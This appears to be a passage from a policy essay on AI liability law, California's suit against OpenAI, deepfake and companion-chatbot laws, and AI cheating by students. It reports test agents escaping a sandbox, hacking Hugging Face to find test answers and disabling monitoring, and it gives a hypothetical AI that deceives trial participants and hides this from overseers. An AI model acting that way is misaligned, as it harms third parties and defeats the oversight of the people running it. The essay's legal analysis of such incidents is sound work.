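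He thinks negligence does somewhat better, because a careful company may owe nothing. Suppose the $10 billion developer in the example could halve the risk with a cheaper measure that costs $8 million. Under strict liability, the measure would save the company $5 million in expected payouts, so the company would skip it. Under negligence, if a court would accept the measure as reasonable care, adopting it would save the full $10 million, so the company would adopt it. The company would still skip the $30 million measure, because its expected loss can't exceed $10 million under any form of liability.

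A company that has already caused a disaster may have even less reason to be careful. If it expects a ruinous judgment in a few years, it might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer in this position would race even faster towards superhuman AI.

### Weil's remedy: damages for near misses

Weil, a law professor, wants courts to make companies pay for the catastrophes they risk, and to collect the money while the companies still have it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It recruits people through deception and coercion and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. But the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of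 a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

and Weil would add that sum to the bill as punitive damages, at $20 million for each participant.

Weil would combine these damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up enough money instead, could not deploy its system. In the example of the $10 billion developer, suppose the law required $100 billion of cover. An insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge at least $100 million, and the $30 million safety measure would pay for itself through a lower premium. This amounts to licensing by insurers, and Weil admits that it is a hybrid of liability and regulation.

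American law would make the punitive damages hard to obtain. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award in the clinical trial case is $2 billion, or 200 times the compensation. At nine times, the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages. Legislatures could drop the requirement of recklessness, but the constitutional limit would be harder to remove.

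The calculation also requires the jury to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Choosing 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent would cut the award from $2 billion to $200 million, and nobody could prove either figure wrong. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. Regulators do have to make that estimate when deciding whether to regulate at all, but unlike Weil's jury, they can require a secure test environment without putting an exact dollar value on the risk.

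Weil concedes that the scheme would work badly if near misses were unlikely. If only one in ten equally risky deployments led to a lawsuit like the one over the trial, developers would expect to pay $200 million for every $2 billion of expected harm. A court could multiply the award by ten to make up the difference, but a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt the company with $10 billion, and the original problem would return.

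The main doubt about requiring insurance is whether insurers would sell enough of it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of American nuclear operators, and the whole industry's cover under it comes to about $16 billion. Insurers know far more about reactors than about frontier models. Weil opposes copying the Act for AI because the public bears any loss above the limit. His proposed insurance requirement applies when a company deploys a system, so it would have to extend to internal tests to cover harm from a system that escapes during one.

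Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability ignores the benefits a model brings to people who do not pay for it. A model that finds security flaws may help some attackers and many more defenders, but its developer would pay for the damage from the attacks and receive little of the value to defenders. Weil would reward such benefits with grants and tax credits instead of excusing the harm.

They also disagree about whether negligence law can deal with behaviour that nobody knows how to prevent. Weil thinks it cannot, because there is no reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless, and cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous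 behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan has the better argument here, though a court would still have to decide how much risk makes a release careless.

### What lawmakers have proposed

The European Commission tried to make fault easier to prove. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant showed that a company had breached certain duties, a court could also have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

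The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 remains in force and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must therefore prove a defect and the resulting damage, but not carelessness. A court can presume the defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. If an AI agent attacked a company's servers, the company would have to rely on other laws.

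US Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue developers for product liability under federal law, without waiting for each state to decide whether software is a product.

The draft SAFE AI Act is better suited to cases where a model escapes. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. On that description, a developer could be liable even if the victim had bought nothing and the model had not been released. The liability clause in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only if the developer had violated the bill.

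Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies under government oversight certify developers that choose to join. In return, those developers would gain protection from tort claims over customers' misuse.

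Ball's plan would replace payment after harm with precaution before it. That could work well if the certifiers were strict, but certifiers that competed for customers would have reason to be lenient, and victims could then no longer rely on liability as a fallback. Courts normally treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, and van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislatures to be careful about changing that.

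| Proposal | Would it cover damage by an agent that escaped an internal test? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | Possibly, with proof of fault | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive, revised | Probably not | Adopted; covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Doubtful | Bill; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |
| SAFE AI Act liability clause | Apparently yes | Discussion draft |
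| RISE Act | No; it limits liability | Bill; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |

A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars companies from defending against a civil claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models made the kind of escape that product liability would not cover. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in what it believed was a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. The models were running as agents, able to use software tools and carry out long tasks with little human direction.

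OpenAI had asked the models to hack only inside the test, but the agents got out. KQED explains that they reasoned Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. They entered its systems using stolen credentials and a software flaw that was not publicly known. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

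Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The known damage was small for an attack by hundreds of agents. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A group of states had written to the company earlier that month, so fear of lawsuits may have contributed to the decision. But the company also had to repair its systems and reputation, so the decision is weak evidence that liability works.

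### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The foundation is the nonprofit parent and controls OpenAI Group PBC. The suit also allows for up to a hundred defendants whom Bonta has not yet named, a common practice in California.

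California Attorney General Bonta relies on two legal grounds other than negligence and product liability. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while ignoring or missing signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

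The other ground is public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger to any computer connected to the internet. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. He also accuses it of stonewalling his investigation. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

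Although Bonta does not sue for negligence, much of his argument would suit a negligence case. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the danger, the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what the court counts. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the penalties would be

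80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which would hardly affect OpenAI. If the court instead found one violation for each of a million misled users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Large totals are possible in practice. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

The orders could matter more than the money. If a judge required OpenAI to isolate its tests and monitor its agents, the company would have to follow those safety rules before any further harm occurred. This would fill part of the gap in American law on testing, but only for OpenAI, and a judge would be doing the work of a specialist regulator. This approach also would not follow Weil's plan, since Bonta has not asked for punitive damages based on how much worse the attack could have been.

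OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

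The suit gives some support to Ramakrishnan's warning that liability discourages companies from looking for danger. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its agents could disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another lab might conclude that it is safer not to study such things. But Bonta also criticizes OpenAI for what it withheld, so staying silent carries legal risk too. Ramakrishnan suggests increasing that risk by making developers pay extra damages when a court holds them liable for a harmful incident they failed to discover or disclose.

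### Folk devil or negligent manufacturer?

Some of California's language is theatrical. The attorney general announced the suit under the heading *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He judges OpenAI's character as well as its conduct, blaming an "internal culture" that puts growth before safety.

Most of the complaint, however, concerns what OpenAI did. Bonta identifies particular tests, safeguards and public statements, and OpenAI can dispute each of them in court. He also acknowledges that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and economic growth. OpenAI has to answer for agents that it built and was running, whereas the young people whom the Hastings magistrates punished in 1964 had to answer partly for what a crowd had done. OpenAI is also a poor example of Cohen's soft target, because it can afford good lawyers and get its reply into the newspapers.

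Bonta refused to use another available folk devil, the rogue machine. In the complaint, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies". *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that at his press conference he rejected the idea of blaming machines and said that the people who build and run them must take responsibility. Pusateri's reply shifts blame to a difficulty that the whole industry shares. Beck would have recognised this spreading of blame as organised irresponsibility, and a suit against one company is a way to end it.

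OpenAI's complaint about being singled out would be stronger if California ignored similar conduct by its competitors. The EU has been investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that hacked outside organisations. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office is also monitoring the rest of the industry, but the office has not announced a comparable suit against another lab. It is reasonable to start with a well-documented case, but if the office never pursued other labs, that would suggest it cared more about finding someone to blame than about making testing safer.

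So far, California appears to be treating OpenAI much as other plaintiffs have treated careless manufacturers. For example, ten Californian cities and counties used public nuisance law to sue companies that had promoted lead paint, and in 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million.

| Question | Negligence law | Revised EU directive | SAFE AI Act clause | California's suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
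| Who bears it? | Anyone who is careless, including developers | Manufacturers, including software developers | Developers | Two OpenAI organisations |
| Before or after harm? | After, with an incentive beforehand | Same | Same | After an attack, with orders to prevent more |
| Instrument | Damages | Damages | Liability to third parties | Court orders, penalties, repayment |
| Enforcer | Civil courts, if victims sue | Same | Civil courts | Attorney general and a civil court |
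| Ground | Carelessness that caused harm | Defective product | Unintended action by a model | Alleged deception and a continuing danger |
| Binding in early December 2026? | Yes | Not until 9 December, through national law | No | Not unless the court orders it |

By these answers, liability is mixed. It assigns blame for a past harm, but it falls mainly on companies and can lead them to act more safely. California's suit resembles industry regulation more than an ordinary damages claim does, because of the orders Bonta is seeking.

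Two other states are pursuing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the Hugging Face intrusion a "massive" data breach. The Florida Attorney General filed a separate suit in June over harm that the state attributes to ChatGPT. He seeks to hold Altman personally liable and accuses him of "utter disregard for the risk to human life". Florida had already opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April over a mass shooting at Florida State University, as the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports.

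It is easier to make a folk devil of Altman than of a corporation, but executives can be held personally liable without being demonized. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making directors and officers pay if their company carelessly causes a catastrophe and had not hired independent experts to investigate the risk. An executive could avoid that liability by hiring the experts, whereas other executives can learn little about what to do differently from Florida's accusation of disregard for human life.

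## Sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots: who is held responsible

Florida's attempt to hold Altman personally liable is unusual because the state rarely has an individual to accuse when a chatbot harms its user. A sexual deepfake, a fabricated sexual image of a real person, starts with someone who wanted it made, whereas a companion chatbot, which a company builds to act as a friend or partner, usually talks to one user with nobody else involved. Both have frightened parents, and fear for children is a classic subject of moral panics. If lawmakers treat the two differently, the reason may be more that deepfakes involve an individual offender than that people fear them differently.

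### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023, American high school students used "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, on pictures of their classmates. One victim, Elliston Berry, was 14. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* describes how quickly both parties took up the bill that followed. Senator Cory Booker briefly held it up over vague wording, then gave way under public pressure. The Senate passed it unanimously, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

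The first part of the US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that it is not a matter of public concern and that its publication caused harm or was intended to. If it shows a child, they must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. Publishing carries up to two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a child.

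This Act makes it an offence to publish a sexual deepfake, but not to make one. A student who makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it on his phone has not broken the Act, although laws on child abuse images may apply. If he posts it, he may have committed the offence, but only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real photograph. A crude fake could fall outside the definition and still humiliate the classmate just as badly.

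The second part applies to websites and apps that mainly carry users' posts or regularly publish intimate images without consent. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. They do not have to search for images that nobody has reported. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can seek up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

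### Prosecutions and enforcement to date

By Beck's count, federal prosecutors had charged three people under the Act by mid-July 2026. James Strahler of Ohio became the first person convicted when he pleaded guilty on 7 April (The Washington Times, 2026). He had harassed at least six women, including former girlfriends. He sent them AI-generated videos in which they appeared to have sex with relatives, and threatened to circulate the videos unless they gave him real nude pictures. He also posted fabricated sexual images of local boys.

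Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in September. His one charge under the Take It Down Act concerned adults and carried at most two years, so at least 13 of the 15 years must be for his other crimes, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse. The sentence is therefore poor evidence of how severely courts will punish deepfakes alone.

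The other two cases will be a better guide. In *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the US Department of Justice accuses Cornelius Shannon, 51, of publishing at least 360 albums of deepfakes depicting about 90 women, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, of publishing about 113 albums depicting about 50 women. Beck reports that one of Hernandez's albums allegedly used graduation pictures from a high school yearbook. Each man faces up to two years in prison, and neither had been convicted when the department announced the charges.

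Authorities have also taken down websites. In June the Justice Department announced that it had used the Act to seize two sites that specialised in fake sexual images of famous women. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that in September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 more sites, which held sexual images of 1,200 people.

The FTC wrote to more than a dozen large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, before the May deadline (Bloomberg Law's *FTC Puts Tech Companies on Alert for Nonconsensual Images Law* (2026)), and later warned 12 nudify sites. It also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests (FTC, 2026). As of early December, no FTC lawsuit or fine under the Act is known. This contrasts sharply with a 15-year prison sentence, but the comparison is a little unfair because the criminal offences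 took effect a year before the removal duty.

Beck thinks the Act works well against prolific or persistent offenders, but doubts it will prevent isolated cases among classmates, colleagues and former partners. Experts told Michigan Public that such crimes are becoming harder to prosecute (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026). Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used over 100 models on the web, so action against any one developer would probably not have stopped him.

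Other laws cover sexual images of children, but the courts have limited those laws. In September 2026 a Utah man received five years in prison for possessing digitally altered images of child sexual abuse, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026). A month earlier, in a different case, a federal appeals panel had held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers the private possession at home of AI-generated abuse images if they depict no real child. The defendant in that case still faces charges of producing and distributing the images.

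### Britain's offences and the Grok episode

England and Wales punish an earlier step. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a crime there since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create one of an adult, or to ask someone else to create it, even if nobody else sees the result. In their Crime and Policing Bill, ministers also proposed making it a crime to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. A person could commit this offence before any image existed, so it combines precautionary timing with penalties for individuals, like the control orders that Zedner studied.

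Parliament had approved the offence of creating deepfakes by June 2025, but ministers brought it into force only in February 2026, after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, users began replying to women's photographs with requests that Grok undress them, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics drew on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok over eight days. According to Computer Weekly (2026), it found that 53 per cent of the images contained people in "minimal attire", 81 per cent of whom presented as women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Both studies counted people in underwear or swimwear, so many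 of the images would fall outside the Take It Down Act, which covers nudity and sexual conduct.

X first placed responsibility on its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's statement that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July, according to Beck, X sued a Grok user after his arrest.

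Officials mostly pursued the company instead. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations, and French police searched X's Paris offices in a criminal inquiry. On 12 January the British media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act 2023 to protect users from illegal content and children from pornography. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X then limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers and blocked such images in countries where they are illegal. The threat of a fine therefore changed the product within weeks, though bad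 publicity and the blocks in Asia may have contributed as much.

Ofcom's formal case against X has moved slowly. Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply before it can rule. It had issued no notice of contravention by February 2026, when it replied to a request for information (*Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, 2026), and it was still publishing updates on the investigation that October. The Online Safety Act also covers chatbots only in part, so Ofcom could investigate X for what appeared on the network, but not xAI for images that people made privately in the separate Grok app.

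Ofcom has since told other platforms to put measures in place against intimate images and deepfakes. Its September announcement (Ofcom, 2026) counts as industry regulation because it concerns duties on companies, although its headline includes the words "crack down".

### Bans on the tools, and the free-speech objections

Minnesota has gone furthest in the United States by banning nudification technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for xAI or for nudify apps, but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A general image editor can do what a nudify app does, so a narrow ban would miss Grok and a broad one could cover software that people mostly use for ordinary photo editing. Britain has the same problem. When ministers confirmed plans to ban nudification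 tools, Burton noted in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* that it was unclear whether the ban would cover general systems such as Grok. The EU's new ban partly avoids the problem because it depends on what a system is for and how people use it.

The main objection to the Take It Down Act concerns the 48-hour rule. The law professor Jess Miers accepts that sharing intimate images without consent does serious harm, but her *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Her claim has some basis in the text. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty of $53,088, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith cannot be sued for it. The criminal offences exempt matters of public concern, but the removal duty does not. A politician could therefore demand the removal of a genuine, newsworthy photograph, and a platform with two days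 to decide would have good reason to agree. The Act also gives the person who posted the image no procedure for objecting, though American copyright law has had one since 1998.

These are faults in the safeguards, and Congress could correct them without giving up fast removal. Even two days is a long time for a 14-year-old whose fake nude is going around her school. Adding a penalty for knowingly false requests and a way to appeal would not slow down honest requests.

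| Question | Take It Down Act: crimes | Take It Down Act: removal duty | British offence of creating deepfakes | Online Safety Act, as applied to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it? | Individuals who publish or threaten to | Platforms | Individuals who create or request | Platforms |
| Before or after harm? | After publication or a threat | After publication, to limit further harm | After creation, even before sharing | Both |
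| Instrument | Prison, fines | Removal within 48 hours, civil penalties | Prison, fines | Risk assessments, safeguards, fines |
| Enforcer | Federal prosecutors and courts | FTC | Police and criminal courts | Ofcom |
| Ground | Broken norm | Broken norm | Broken norm | Broken norm and risk to users |
| Binding in December 2026? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he killed himself in Florida in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and had formed a romantic attachment to one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. That October, Garcia sued the company, its two founders, and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She argued that the service was a defective product and that the company had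 designed it to keep children talking without adequate protection.

Character.AI replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case, saying she was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. She also let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google on undisclosed terms, so there was no trial and no higher court ruled on either question.

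Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. They allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his mother and gave him information about suicide methods. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he started using it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around the safeguards. The suit was pending in early 2026.

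OpenAI, in citing its terms of use, and X, in its statement about Grok, both pointed to the conduct of users. The argument is stronger for X, whose users were harming other people. A child who evades a safety feature while thinking about suicide is the person the feature was supposed to protect.

### Laws, bills and company age limits

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user and meet social needs, but not to customer-service bots or most video game characters. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user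 at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law carries no criminal penalty and does not bar children from using chatbots. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that no developer could rule out such harms, so the bill would amount to a complete ban for minors.

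Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed such a ban in October 2025. Their GUARD Act, as introduced, would prohibit companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18 and require chatbots to state every 30 minutes that they are not human. It would also create two federal crimes, one for making a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it may solicit minors for sexual conduct, and another concerning chatbots that encourage suicide, self-harm or violence. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $100,000 and no prison term. A large developer could easily pay that fine unless prosecutors counted many offences.

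Companies also set limits of their own. A day after the senators introduced the bill, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. OpenAI had added parental controls in September, and in January 2026 it began using software to estimate which ChatGPT users were minors, who receive a more restricted version. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters the same month. No statute yet required these steps, but the companies were under pressure from lawsuits and the threat of legislation. They can also reverse the steps at any time.

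To exclude children, the GUARD Act would require every chatbot user to open an account and prove their age, for example with an identity document. Adults would lose anonymity when they ask about their health or sexuality, and companies would hold more sensitive data that hackers could steal. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in June 2025 because states may keep sexual material from children. Most of a chatbot's output to a 17-year-old is not sexual, so a ban on all conversation would be harder to defend. SB 243 restricts much less speech but also protects minors less, because its special rules for them apply only if the operator knows the user's age.

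| Question | Garcia and Raine suits | SB 243 | GUARD Act | Company age limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it? | Companies and some executives | Chatbot operators | Companies; all users must prove their age | Companies; minors lose access |
| Before or after harm? | After a death | Mostly before | Before | Before |
| Instrument | Damages | Notices, crisis procedures, reports | Ban for minors, age checks, civil and criminal fines | Restricted accounts, age estimates |
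| Enforcer | Civil courts | Civil courts, if injured users sue | Attorneys general; criminal courts | The company itself |
| Ground | Alleged defects and carelessness | Uncertain hazard | Uncertain hazard; broken norm for the crimes | Uncertain hazard |
| Binding? | Garcia settled; Raine undecided in early 2026 | Yes | No, a bill | No |

### How large are the harms?

Surveys give a rough idea of how many young people encounter sexual deepfakes. Thorn, an American charity that works against child sexual exploitation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report. One in eight knew someone who had been targeted with a deepfake nude, one in 17 had been a victim, and 2 per cent admitted to having made one. UNICEF estimated in February 2026, from surveys in 11 countries, that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. These figures are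 enough to show that the problem is real, but they depend on what people know and are willing to report, and a victim may never learn that an image exists.

For companion chatbots, use is much easier to measure than harm. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in spring 2025. It found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one regularly. OpenAI reported that October that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is

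0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week.

This figure shows how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, but not how many of them ChatGPT makes worse. About one in 20 American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service this large will have many such users.

Studies suggest that chatbots can both help and harm users. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These were enthusiastic users describing their own experience, so the result may not apply to others. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment with 981 adults and found that those who chose to use a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But lonely people may use chatbots more, and the study included no children. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many suicides chatbots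 have caused or prevented.

The evidence of harm is therefore stronger for deepfakes than for chatbots, because the victim, the image and the act are all identifiable. That alone could justify responding to the two differently. Prosecutors need a specific wrong, while a rule such as SB 243's crisis procedure imposes a small enough burden to be worth having even if chatbots seldom cause a death.

### Does the presence of an offender explain the difference?

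A Massachusetts case involved similar harm, but the accused was a person rather than a machine. Michelle Carter was 17 in 2014 when she urged her boyfriend, by text message and telephone, to kill himself, which he did. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 and ordered her to serve 15 months in jail. The Raines accuse ChatGPT of comparable conduct, but there was no person for the police to arrest, so the family sued the manufacturer. Parents' fear for their children could be the same in both cases, which supports the idea that having an offender to punish matters more than the kind of fear.

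Authorities can pursue a company even when there are guilty individuals to find. Thousands of people had asked Grok for illegal images, yet most of the official action was against X. The practical reasons were that a regulator can make one company change its product faster than police can trace thousands of users, many of them anonymous or abroad, and that Grok had generated and posted the images itself. The same reasoning helps explain the platform duties in the Take It Down Act. Sending Strahler to prison does not remove the pictures he posted, but a platform can delete them without anyone deciding who was to blame.

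The criminal clauses of the GUARD Act are a second difficulty, because legislators turned to criminal law even though no user had done anything wrong. But the clauses target developers who know of a danger or recklessly ignore it, so they partly make up for the lack of an offending user by defining another offender. The Garcia and Raine families did something similar when they sued founders and a chief executive as well as the companies.

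Existing law also shaped the responses. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects American websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress therefore had to create a new legal duty for platforms to remove deepfakes. Without that duty, a victim could do little except pursue the person who posted the image. Section 230 probably does not cover the words a company's own chatbot generates, so Garcia could sue the company directly.

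A person can also contribute to harm without being held responsible. Users write most of the characters on Character.AI, so a user probably wrote the chatbot that Setzer loved. Garcia did not sue that person, and no prosecutor is known to have looked for them. Writing a romantic character from a television series broke no norm, and the writer could hardly have foreseen a child's death, whereas Strahler knew whom he was hurting.

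## Students accused of using AI to cheat

When a student hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote, the university always has someone to accuse, because the student's name is on it. Students are also close to what Cohen called a soft target, because few can afford a lawyer and the institution that accuses them usually decides the case too. A university or school is a small control culture in which lecturers report suspicions, panels hear cases, and penalties range from a lost mark to expulsion.

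### How many students use AI, and how many are caught

The *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, found that 95 per cent of 1,054 undergraduates used AI and 94 per cent used it to help with assessed work. Many courses allow some uses of a chatbot, such as explaining a difficult article, so these figures do not measure cheating. Another study, covered in Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026), found that almost a third of students said they did not use AI in their studies at all. Nobody knows how many students break the rules on AI, because those who do have an obvious reason to deny it.

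Universities prove far fewer cases of cheating with AI. The Guardian's *Revealed*, a 2025 investigation based on freedom of information requests, counted almost 7,000 proven cases at British universities in 2023-24. That was 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 a year earlier, and early figures pointed to about 7.5 for 2024-25. But the newspaper expected proven plagiarism to fall from 15.2 to about 8.5 per 1,000 in 2024-25, which would lower the combined rate from 20.3 to 16. The rise in AI cases may reflect students switching from copying to chatbots, whose use is harder to prove, more than an increase in cheating.

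The same shift occurred at London South Bank University, where misconduct cases fell from 769 in 2020/21 to 101 in 2024/25 while AI cases rose from none to 21, according to its *FOI 25036 Response*.

### Diffusion, escalation and innovation on campus

All three of the processes by which Cohen saw control expand have occurred at universities.

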